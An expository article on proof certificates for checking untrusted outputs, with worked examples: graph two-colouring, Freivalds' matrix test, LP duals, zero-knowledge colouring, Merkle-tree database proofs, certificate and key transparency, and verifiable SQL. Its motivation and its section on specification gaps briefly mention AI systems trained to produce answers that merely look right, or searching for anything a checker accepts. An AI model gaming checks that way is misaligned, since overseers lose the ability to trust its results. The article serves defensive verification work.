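# Proof certificates for untrusted AI systems: checking results, computations and learned models

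## What a proof certificate is

A proof certificate is data that comes with an answer and lets a simple program confirm that the answer is right, even if its source is untrusted. The idea is much older than computers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra gave a partial check for multiplication results.

AI systems have made the need for proof certificates more pressing. An AI system can return a schedule, a program or a mathematical proof that its user could not have produced and has no good reason to trust. The answer may contain a mistake, training may have rewarded answers that merely look right, or someone may have tampered with the system. If a second AI system judges the answer, the user has to trust that system too. A certificate helps when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

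The *prover* is the untrusted party, person or AI system that produces the answer and the certificate. The *checker* is the trusted procedure that reads both and accepts or rejects; it is usually called the *verifier* when it exchanges messages with the prover. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) treats distrust of the prover as the starting point of any proof system, since a verifier who trusts the prover needs no proof. An accepted certificate establishes an exact formal statement, the *specification*. A good checker has *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim gets it accepted, always or with high probability. Soundness means that the checker rejects a false claim whatever the prover does, except perhaps with some small stated probability, the *soundness error*. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted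 certificate to mean what it should, including the checker, the compiler that translated it, the hardware, and any axioms or cryptographic assumptions.

### Splitting a graph into two groups

A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. Suppose a user wants to know whether the points can be split into two groups so that every edge runs from one group to the other. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, which gives the user nothing to help judge the answer. The program that McConnell and colleagues use as their first example also returns the two groups if the answer is yes, or an odd cycle (a closed loop with an odd number of edges) if the answer is no.

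For example, a graph might have five points a, b, c, d and e, with the edges a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e and b–e. The program answers yes and returns the groups {a, c, e} and {b, d}. The checker goes through the five edges, confirms that every edge has one end in each group, and accepts.

If the last edge joins e to a instead of b, the edges form a ring, and the program answers no and returns the cycle a, b, c, d, e, a. The checker confirms that each step follows an edge of the graph, that the cycle closes, and that its length, five, is odd. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) uses a cycle like this one to show why this rules out every possible split. If a is red, then b must be blue, c red, d blue and e red, so a must also be blue, which is a contradiction.

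The program needs little extra work to produce the certificate. It colours a starting point red, that point's neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, and records which point each colour came from. On the ring, starting from a, it colours b and e blue and then c and d red. Both ends of the edge c–d are now red. The program uses its records to trace back from c through b to a, and from d through e to a. These two paths and the edge c–d form the odd cycle.

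Soundness here follows from the short colouring argument. Completeness requires that every graph without a valid split contain an odd cycle, because otherwise an honest prover could be right but have no certificate to give. The user does not need to know this. For other problems, proving that a certificate always exists can be difficult, but only the program's designer has to deal with this.

### The witness predicate

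In the formal version, a certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w, which is another word for the certificate. A *witness predicate* W(x, y, w) is a test that comes out true or false, and the algorithm must always return a y and a w that make it true. The specification has two parts: a precondition φ(x), which the input must meet, and a postcondition ψ(x, y), which a correct output satisfies. The central requirement on W is then:

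If φ(x) and W(x, y, w) hold, then ψ(x, y) holds.

In the example, x is the graph, y is the yes-or-no answer, w is the pair of groups or the cycle, and W is the series of look-ups. The precondition is only that x is a graph, so it is easy to overlook. It matters more when a program searches a sorted list. To certify that a number is missing, the program can point to two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. But in the unsorted list 2, 9, 5, the entries 2 and 9 would pass this test for 5, and a checker that did not confirm the list was sorted would wrongly accept that 5 is missing.

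McConnell and colleagues add that W must be trivial to evaluate and that the implication above must have a simple proof. Without these conditions, almost anything would count as certifying. A program could provide the full record of its run as the witness. Anyone could check the record step by step, but they would have to prove the program correct to conclude that the answer is right. Or W could be ψ itself, which leaves nothing to prove but requires the checker to solve the original problem. The paper lists several ways to make "trivial" precise, such as a test that runs in linear time or has a formally verifiable program, but doesn't settle on one. McConnell and colleagues accept that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is a matter of taste. *GraphTrials* (2024), a paper on visual proofs about graphs, also calls the two conditions vague. The vagueness seems to have done little harm.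 The 2010 survey already counted more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and Beyer (2025), in *Certifying Software Verification*, uses the same scheme as the starting point for software verification tools.

A rejection carries less information than an acceptance. When the checker rejects, either the output or the witness is faulty, and the user cannot tell which, so the rejected answer may still be right.

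### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It takes different kinds of evidence to show that an answer is right, that a computer ran a program correctly, and that the program is right on every input.

Suppose the two-group program has a bug and ignores the last edge on its list. On the ring it skips the edge e–a, so it answers yes and returns {a, c, e} and {b, d}. A checker for the answer rejects this because e and a are in the same group. A proof that the computer ran the program correctly would rightly pass, because the computer did exactly what the faulty program prescribes. Similarly, a proof that a particular language model produced a particular reply can be sound even if the reply is false.

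The buggy program returns the same two groups when it is run on the earlier graph, with b–e as the last edge. This time they are correct, and the checker accepts them. An accepted certificate therefore shows that the program's answer for this graph is correct, but it is no evidence that the program will get the next graph right.

To show that a program is right on every input, someone has to prove a theorem about the program itself, not just the underlying algorithm. The developers of LEDA, a library of graph and geometry algorithms, used a well-known and correct algorithm to test whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, without crossing edges, of a graph that their program had classified as impossible to draw that way. They needed some days to find the bug, and they concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its users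 can check.

These claims can be combined. If a program is right on every input, and a computer ran it correctly on this input, then its answer is right. McConnell and colleagues use this to show that any deterministic program with a formal correctness proof has a certifying counterpart, at least in a weak sense, that is at most a constant factor slower. The witness consists of the program text, the correctness proof and the record of the run. They admit that this method isn't practical, since people mostly want certificates for programs that they can't feasibly prove correct.

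### Where the trust goes

With a certificate, the user has to trust the checker and the specification instead of the prover. This helps mostly because the checker is smaller than the program it checks. LEDA's program for finding maximum matchings (the largest possible set of edges of which no two share a point) has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The drawing test has 900 lines, and its checker has 130.

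Short programs can be wrong too. Kurt Mehlhorn, one of LEDA's creators, used to answer doubts about its checkers by saying that they were simple enough to be assumed correct. He and his colleagues later set out to formally verify the checker for graph matchings (Alkassar, Böhme et al., 2013, *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*) and found that it never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching belonged to the graph. A faulty or dishonest prover could have made some up.

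Their repaired and verified checker still has a trusted base. LEDA is written in C++, which their tools could not handle, so they worked on a version in C. They verified the code with VCC, an automatic tool that relies on another program, Z3, to prove the required conditions. They proved the mathematics in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. Its guarantee depends on a small core, the *kernel*. The trusted base also includes the compiler, the processor and the team's transfer of statements from one tool to the other. This is far less than the user would otherwise have to trust, but a single fault in the wrong place can let a false answer through.

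The specification can fail in a different way, by leaving out a requirement. Suppose a sorting program's specification asks only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, and the checker needs its own copy of the input in case the program has altered it. The difference between what a formal statement requires and what people meant by it is the *specification gap*. No checker can detect this gap, because it tests only against the formal statement. The danger probably grows with the prover's ability, since a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find the gap.

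### Random challenges, commitments and zero knowledge

The certificates described so far have a soundness error of zero. For example, no string will pass as an odd cycle in a graph that has none. Some claims have no known certificate that is both short and fixed, and the prover's evidence is sometimes meant to stay secret. In these cases, a verifier can question the prover and accept a small chance of error.

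Such protocols often use a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. The requirements set by NIST, the US standards institute, are meant to ensure that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output.

A *commitment* lets the prover fix a piece of data now and reveal all or part of it later, without being able to change it. The prover can make one by hashing the data together with a random string and sending the hash to the verifier. Without the random string, if the data had only a few possible values, the verifier could discover it by hashing each value and comparing the results with the commitment.

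A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Formally, this means the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the prover.

Goldreich describes a protocol that combines these pieces, and it works on the five-point ring. The ring needs three groups, such as {a, c}, {b, d} and {e}. To prove that three are enough without revealing the groups, the prover numbers them 1, 2 and 3 in random order and sends a separate commitment to each point's number. The verifier picks an edge at random. The prover opens the commitments for its two ends, and the verifier checks that the numbers differ. They then repeat this with a fresh random numbering. In each round the verifier sees only two different random numbers, which anyone could have made up, so the proof reveals nothing about the groups.

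If the prover had claimed that two groups suffice, at least one of the five edges would have had both ends in the same group, whatever the commitments contained. A random choice finds that edge at least one time in five, so the prover survives one round with probability at most 4/5 and 62 rounds with probability below one in a million. The verifier's choice has to be unpredictable, because a prover who knew the edge in advance could put different numbers on its two ends and ignore the rest. Larger graphs can need more rounds. With one bad edge among a thousand, the same assurance takes about 14,000. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025), a draft specification for internet use, describes a class of zero-knowledge proofs with the same three moves of commitment, challenge and response.

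A certificate can accompany a database's reply to a query, the run of a program, a piece of code, a numerical result in science, a language model's output, a claim about a trained model's accuracy, or the history of a model's training. It can also be a full mathematical proof, like the machine-checked proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026. The British programme Safeguarded AI is based on having powerful, untrusted AI systems search for proofs and simple programs check them.

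## From 1977: answers that are easier to check than to find

A certifying program has to produce extra data along with its answer. For some problems the answer is enough, because a checker can test it directly with a fraction of the computation needed to find it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the best-known example in 1977. His test checks whether the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) is correct.

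### Freivalds' test

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications of single numbers, since each of the n² entries of the product is a sum of n terms. Suppose a prover returns a matrix C and claims that AB = C. The checker tosses a coin to set each of the n entries of a vector r to zero or one. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If the claim is true, the two results are equal for every r. The checker never computes AB, and its three multiplications of a matrix by a vector take n² multiplications of single numbers each.

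Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A faulty prover returns a C whose last entry is 51. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

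The error is in the second column, so the checker detects it only when the second entry of r is 1. One test therefore misses it with probability one half.

A wrong C passes the test with probability at most one half, whatever its size. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. The test compares ABr with Cr, and in the row containing d, their difference is a sum that includes d times the j-th entry of r. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so at most one of the two values can make the sum zero and hide the error. Twenty independent tests all miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is just under one in a million. If the checker instead draws each entry of r from a million different numbers, at most one of them hides the error, so a single test is about as reliable as twenty.

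The checker must choose r after the prover hands over C, because a prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything.

For n = 10,000, the textbook method needs a trillion multiplications and twenty tests need six billion. Faster methods of multiplication narrow this gap. Researchers measure them by the exponent ω, roughly the smallest number for which n^ω operations are enough. Volker Strassen proved in 1969 that ω is below 2.81. The best bound from the line of work that followed was 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). In autumn 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) then gave a simplified proof that holds over every field, with a version for the proof assistant Lean.

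A long-standing conjecture held that the exponent is 2, which would mean that computing a product takes hardly more work than checking one. On 24 November 2026, however, OpenAI released a preprint claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the preprint came with a machine-checked proof of only part of the argument. If the whole argument holds, Freivalds' test takes less work than any possible method of multiplication once the matrices are large enough, by a factor that grows roughly like the fourth root of n.

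### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this kind of test into a general method in 1989. They proposed checking only the run the user cares about, because proving a program correct is laborious and trying it on sample inputs leaves all other inputs untested.

A *program checker* receives an input x and may run the program P on x and on other inputs it chooses. If P is correct on every input, the checker must approve with high probability. If P's answer on x is wrong, it must report a fault with high probability. If P is right on x but wrong somewhere else, either verdict is allowed. Apart from its calls to P, the checker must take much less time than solving the problem would. Otherwise it could solve the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

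One of their examples is testing whether two graphs G and H are the same apart from the names of their points. If P outputs yes, the checker can use further calls to P to work out which point corresponds to which, and then compare the edges. If P outputs no, the checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, renames the chosen graph's points at random, and runs P to test whether the result matches G. If the two graphs differ, a correct P outputs yes exactly when the coin picked G. If they are the same, the renamed copy gives no information about the coin toss, so P's output agrees with the toss with probability one half. The probability that it agrees in all of twenty rounds is below one in a million.

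At the time, nobody knew of a short written certificate that would prove two arbitrary graphs different, so questioning the program achieved something that no known certificate could. The definition assumes that P gives the same answer to the same input, whatever it was asked before. An AI system that adapts to its questioner may not do this. The scrambled-graph test still works on such a system, because remembering earlier questions doesn't help P guess a fresh coin toss, but other program checkers may fail.

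### Certificates for "nothing larger" and "nothing better"

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Dividing both numbers by 18 shows that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. For that, a certifying program adds two whole numbers, the *Bézout coefficients*, here 4 and −5:

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger. A prover who claimed 9 would find no coefficients to go with it, since every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. Euclid's ancient method for finding the divisor yields the coefficients with a little extra bookkeeping. (In 2024 researchers trained language models to output them.)

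*Linear programming* has a similar certificate, and it matters more in practice because companies use linear programs to plan production and transport. Suppose a bakery earns 5 for each batch of bread and 4 for each batch of cake. Each batch takes one hour in the oven, which is free for 4 hours. Bread takes 2 sacks of flour and cake takes 1, and there are 6 sacks. With x batches of bread and y of cake, neither of them negative, the bakery wants to maximise 5x + 4y subject to

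x + y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 6.

The prover returns the plan x = 2, y = 2, which earns 18, and two multipliers, 3 for the oven and 1 for the flour. The checker first confirms that the plan respects both limits. It then multiplies the first limit by 3, adds the second, and gets

3(x + y) + (2x + y) = 5x + 4y ≤ 3 × 4 + 6 = 18.

So no plan can earn more than 18. The multipliers are a solution of a second linear program, called the *dual*. They must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees completeness, meaning that whenever a best plan exists, some set of multipliers gives a bound equal to its value.

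The match can fail when the answer must be in whole numbers. For example, a hall might have applications for five talks, any two of which overlap. For each of the ten pairs, the limit is that the amounts held of the two talks add up to at most 1. Multiplying each limit by 1/4 and adding them all shows that the total is at most 2.5. No other multipliers give a smaller bound, because holding half of every talk would satisfy all ten limits and total 2.5. But the hall can hold only one talk, since each must be held whole and any two overlap.

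A faulty test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges led the developers of the LEDA software library to certificates. They needed evidence for both possible answers. If the graph can be drawn this way, the program returns the order of the edges around each point. The checker uses this order to trace the regions of the drawing and, for a connected graph, confirms that points minus edges plus regions equals 2 (Euler's formula). If the graph cannot be drawn this way, the program returns a part of it that rules out such a drawing. By a theorem that Kazimierz Kuratowski published in 1930, every graph that cannot be drawn without crossing edges contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the edges. In one, five points are all joined to each other. In the other, each of three points is joined to each of three others.

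The five-point pattern rules out a drawing without crossings because it has too many edges. With 5 points and 10 edges, such a drawing would have 7 regions by Euler's formula. Each region would have at least 3 sides, for a total of at least 21, but 10 edges have only 20 sides. The graph that arrived in 1993 contained neither pattern, so a certifying version of the program could not have produced a valid certificate for its wrong answer.

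### Constructions and counterexamples found by AI

A checker for answers like these does not depend on how the prover found them, so it works just as well when the prover is an AI system. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where one explicit object can settle a question.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, produced such objects in 2025, including schemes for multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications. Strassen's scheme for 2 × 2 matrices needs seven multiplications instead of eight. Two of its products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Adding them cancels the a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. Checking a whole scheme means comparing coefficients like this for every entry. That takes 64 comparisons for 2 × 2 matrices and 4,096 for 4 × 4 matrices, which is trivial for a computer.

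Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and R&D World reported improved schemes for 14 other sizes. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version without complex numbers. A catalogue at the University of Lille offers that version in a format that computer algebra software can read.

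The comparisons establish that the scheme is correct and uses 48 multiplications, but not that it is faster. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* that the first program for the version without complex numbers needed 315 additions, subtractions and scalings, while the best program with 49 multiplications needs 156. They have since reduced the 315 to 204.

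A single example disproved the *Jacobian conjecture*. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a point (x, y, z) into three new numbers by addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near a point, and wherever the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture, from 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the new century, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

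On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The three new numbers are:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) lists three points that this map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4), which a reader can confirm in a few seconds. Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first number of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because the map sends different points to the same place, it cannot be reversed.

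The remaining step is to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Computer algebra does this exactly, but a random test in the style of Freivalds would also work. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not the constant −2, it would equal −2 at a random point with probability at most 18/N, where each coordinate is drawn at random from N different numbers. With N = 18 million, one evaluation has a soundness error of at most one in a million.

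Finding the map was much harder. By Tao's count, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must all vanish, while a general map of this degree has far fewer free coefficients, so a brute-force search looked hopeless. Within two days of the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) had confirmed both facts in Isabelle/HOL and extended the example to every dimension above three. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

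None of these checks explains why the map works, but no explanation was needed to rely on the answer. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits a geometric explanation to David Speyer, who gave it four days after the announcement. It starts from the tangent lines of a plane curve. Several tangents usually pass through the same point of the plane, so a map that sweeps along them reaches that point several times.

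### Claims without a known short witness

A scheme with 48 multiplications proves that 48 are enough. It is no evidence that 47 are too few.

The difference appears even in the task of splitting a graph's points into groups so that no two joined points share a group. If two groups are not enough, the graph always contains an odd cycle, which proves it. With three groups, a valid split is still easy to check, but nobody has found a kind of short proof that covers every graph that cannot be split. Four points that are all joined to each other prove that a split is impossible, but some graphs with no such four points cannot be split either. One example is a ring of five points with a sixth point joined to all of them. The sixth point needs a group to itself, and the remaining two groups are not enough for the ring because it is an odd cycle. This argument is short, but it works only for graphs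 that contain such a ring and centre.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short witness that can be checked quickly, and *co-NP* is the class in which every "no" has one. Whether a graph can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group is a question in both classes. With three groups, the question is still in NP, but most researchers believe it is not in co-NP. Claims that something is the best possible often combine an NP claim with a co-NP claim. For example, "the cheapest timetable costs 100" means that a timetable costing 100 exists, which can be proved by producing it, and that none costs less.

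Some claims of non-existence have short witnesses. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. For 7, the certificate contains the number 3 and the factorisation 6 = 2 × 3. The checker divides 3⁶, 3³ and 3² by 7 and finds the remainders 1, 6 and 2. Since the first is 1 and the other two are not, the powers of 3 must run through all six nonzero remainders before they repeat, which would be impossible if 7 had a divisor between 1 and 7. For larger primes, the certificate must also prove that the factors it uses are prime.

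Without such a shortcut, the evidence can be enormous. Since 1976, the best known scheme for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices has used 23 multiplications, and 729 comparisons confirm that it works. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that 22 are too few in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, the left-hand factor of each product is one of 511 possible sums of entries of the first matrix. Tomar listed, up to symmetry, all 75,327,600 sets of 22 such factors that met certain necessary conditions, and a further search showed that none could be completed to a working scheme. Lean checked the certificates of these searches. Other exhaustive searches also produce this type of evidence.

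The result also covers schemes with whole-number coefficients, because replacing each even coefficient with 0 and each odd one with 1 would turn such a scheme into one for this arithmetic. It doesn't cover schemes that use fractions such as 1/2, for which the minimum is still somewhere between 19 and 23.

Other answers lack a witness because nobody has written down what a correct answer is. If a user asks an AI system whether to accept a job or how to treat an illness, there is no formal condition for a checker to test. A checker can confirm the arithmetic in the reply, but not that the advice is good. In some cases, experience can show how well an answer works. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. That figure describes the rule's performance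 after more than a year in use and does not guarantee how it will perform on new workloads.

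## From 1979: proofs that a database answered correctly

Checking a matrix product or a split of a graph requires the whole input. Someone who queries a database on another company's server does not have the whole database, and keeping a full copy would defeat the purpose of using the server. In 1979 Ralph Merkle described a way to check a record against a single short hash of the whole database.

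### Eight records and one root

Take eight records, r₁ to r₈. Their owner hashes each record to get h₁ to h₈, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, the *root*:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The user keeps only the root, which is 32 bytes long with the common hash function SHA-256. When the server later returns r₃, it also sends three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The user hashes r₃ and combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, then with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and finally with h₅₋₈ to get a root. The user accepts r₃ if this root matches the one they kept.

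Suppose a dishonest server changes r₃ and the checker still computes the right root. The original tree and the checker's calculation then start from different records but end at the same hash, so at some level two different inputs must have given the same output. With a good hash function, such a pair is infeasible to find. The root is therefore a commitment to all eight records and their order.

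Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Thirty levels are enough for 2³⁰ records, slightly more than a billion, so a proof for one of a billion records takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Records that are missing

A server can also cheat by leaving out a record. Sorting the records before building the tree lets the checker detect this. Suppose the eight records have the numbers 12, 19, 23, 31, 40, 57, 66 and 81. To prove that there is no record 35, the server returns records 31 and 40 with their hashes. The left and right turns on the way to the root show the checker that these records are in positions 4 and 5, so there is no record between them.

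The same method shows that the answer to a range query is complete. If the user asks for all records from 20 to 50, the server returns 23, 31 and 40, plus the neighbours just outside the range, 19 and 57. These five records fill positions 2 to 6, and two more hashes, h₁ and h₇₈, connect them to the root. Dropping 31 would leave a gap at position 4.

These proofs still fail if the owner did not sort the records. WhatsApp avoids this problem in its directory of encryption keys by using a tree in which a record's label determines its position. The server can then prove that a label is absent by showing that its only possible position is empty.

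### The current database, and the same one for everybody

A matching root does not show that the data are current. A server could answer from last month's database, and every hash would match last month's root. It could also keep two databases and give different users different roots, which is called a *split view*. The largest systems that deal with these problems protect encryption keys on the web and in messaging.

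A browser that connects to a bank needs evidence that the key it receives is the bank's. A company called a certificate authority vouches for the key in a *web certificate*. Unlike a proof certificate, this is only a signed statement, and the browser cannot check from it that the authority was right. In 2011 attackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and issued false web certificates. Work began that year on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. Each log is a hash tree that grows only at its right-hand end, and its operator signs the root.

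An *inclusion proof* shows that a web certificate is in the log, and works like the three hashes for r₃. A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose a log with root H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆) grows from six entries to eight. The operator sends h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The checker recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root, H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)), from all three. If both results match the actual roots, the first six entries are unchanged.

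Neither proof shows that an entry is legitimate. If an attacker tricks an authority into issuing a web certificate for the bank's address, the log will include it correctly. Independent *monitors* therefore search the logs for web certificates that a site's owner never requested. This detects fraud only after the certificate has been issued, and sometimes after the attacker has used the key.

Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the original design also let a log immediately return a signed promise to add a web certificate, usually within 24 hours, and that important logs missed this deadline several times. Newer *static* logs add the entry before they reply, and they store the tree as fixed files, which are cheaper to serve than a database. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt, where Aas works, was spending nearly seven figures a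 year on cloud services for its old logs, and each six-month section took up 7 to 10 terabytes. It planned to stop writing to those logs in December 2025, when McPherrin (2025), in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, announced that their static replacements were ready for use.

The logs received 10.94 billion web certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which cites Cloudflare's data. That number probably includes many duplicates, since authorities submit the same certificate to several logs. About 17% of entries now go to static logs.

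Messaging services have a similar problem. To write to Alice, Bob's phone gets her public key from the service and uses it to encrypt messages so that only she can read them. A compromised server could supply an attacker's key, and the attacker could read each message and pass it on. *Key transparency* puts every change of key in a log. The messaging service Signal launched its version in August 2026, and *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes how it works.

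Signal's log lists changes in order of arrival, which would make Alice's entry slow to find, so Signal publishes a new index of everyone listed so far with each new entry. In the simplest case, where Alice has a single entry, the search starts with the index published with the middle entry. If Alice is in it, her entry is in the first half of the log, and otherwise it is in the second. Repeating this halving about 30 times is enough for a billion entries. Alice's phone follows the same steps to check her own key, so it reads the entries that Bob's phone relies on.

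To prevent split views, auditors check that each index repeats the previous one with a single change, and they sign only one version. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026) explains that the app requires signatures from three auditors, run by the firm itself, Cloudflare and Signal. Each must have endorsed the log within the last seven days, so a fully malicious server could keep up a split view for at most a week before users started to see warnings.

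The auditors see only scrambled data, so they cannot tell whether a recorded key is really Alice's. Her phone has to detect any false entry. Bob also has to look her up again later, because an attacker could insert a false key and then restore the right one. Even when this works, it shows only which key belongs to a phone number, not who controls the number.

WhatsApp publishes updates to its directory in numbered batches, and Cloudflare checks that the numbers are consecutive and that each batch has a unique hash. Cloudflare has done this since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*, and it now audits Signal too. Signal's requirement for three signatures limits the damage if one auditor is dishonest.

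### Joins, sums and filters

Many database queries ask for a calculation as well as stored records. Zhang, Genkin and colleagues, in *vSQL* (2017), use a small table of employees to introduce SQL, the usual language for such queries:

| Number | Name | Age | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | John | 28 | 45,000 |
| 1905 | Kate | 31 | 55,000 |
| 1908 | Lisa | 44 | 70,000 |
| 2117 | Leo | 23 | 39,000 |
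| 2003 | Alice | 29 | 34,000 |

Suppose a user asks for every employee under 35 who earns more than 40,000. With a hash tree sorted by age, the server has to send the records of all four employees under 35, although only John and Kate qualify. To prove an average over a million rows this way, it would have to send every row.

Researchers first extended the hash tree into *authenticated data structures*, which support short proofs for particular kinds of query, such as ranges or joins (combining two tables by matching values). *IntegriDB* (Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou, 2015) covers more of SQL, including 12 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard test for business databases.

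Zhang, Genkin and colleagues instead treated the query as a general computation. The server provides a *succinct proof*, a cryptographic proof that is much shorter than the computation and much quicker to check than rerunning it would be. This works for any SQL query and for updates. After an update, the server proves that a new commitment matches the changed database, so the user never has to see the data.

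To prove that a list was sorted correctly, it is faster to prove that the output is in ascending order and has the same entries as the input than to prove every step of the sort. *ZKSQL* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2023) checks that the entries match with a random test much like Freivalds'. It turns the list 3, 1, 2 into the polynomial (x − 3)(x − 1)(x − 2), which does not depend on the order of the entries. At x = 10 this polynomial equals 504, and so does the one for 1, 2, 3, but the one for 1, 2, 2 equals 576. If two lists of n entries differ in more than their order, their polynomials are equal at fewer than n points, so a random x from a huge range almost certainly exposes the difference.

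For a join, the server must also prove that it left out no match. The vSQL paper's second table lists departments for employees 1905, 1906, 1908, 2003, 2022 and 2117. The paper gives the result of joining its two tables as Kate, Lisa and Alice with their departments. All three are correct, but the result omits Leo, number 2117, who is in both tables.

The method in *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) would catch this. The server divides each table into rows that have a match and rows that supposedly have none, and proves that the two parts together make up the original table. It then merges the unmatched numbers from one table with all the numbers in the other, sorts them, and proves that each is larger than the one before. If the server treats Leo as unmatched, the merged list ends in 2117, 2117, and the proof fails. If it treats him as matched, only John's 2019 is left over from the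 first table, and the list rises at every step.

ZKSQL and PoneglyphDB also keep the database secret. The user learns only the answer and some public facts, such as the layout of the tables. ZKSQL needs a live exchange of messages with the user, and its proof convinces only that user. PoneglyphDB produces a single proof that anyone can check later.

| System | Rows in largest table | Query | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
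|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegriDB (2015) | 6 million | TPC-H query 19 | 6,422 s | 0.232 s | 184 kB |
| PoneglyphDB (2024) | 60,000 | TPC-H query 1 | 180 s | 0.617 s | 8.6 kB |
| TruthTable (2026) | 1 million | TPC-H average | 55 s | 0.032 s | 24 kB |

The queries and computers differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. PoneglyphDB's proving time grows almost in proportion to the data, reaching 683 seconds for 240,000 rows. The figures for a million rows come from *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026). Its system can prove 17 of the 22 TPC-H queries and proves queries 6.3 to 63 times faster than earlier systems, partly because it plans each query to be quick to prove instead of quick to run. In the documentation for its own software, *proof-of-sql 0.123.5*, the company Space and Time reports times under a second for some queries over a million rows.

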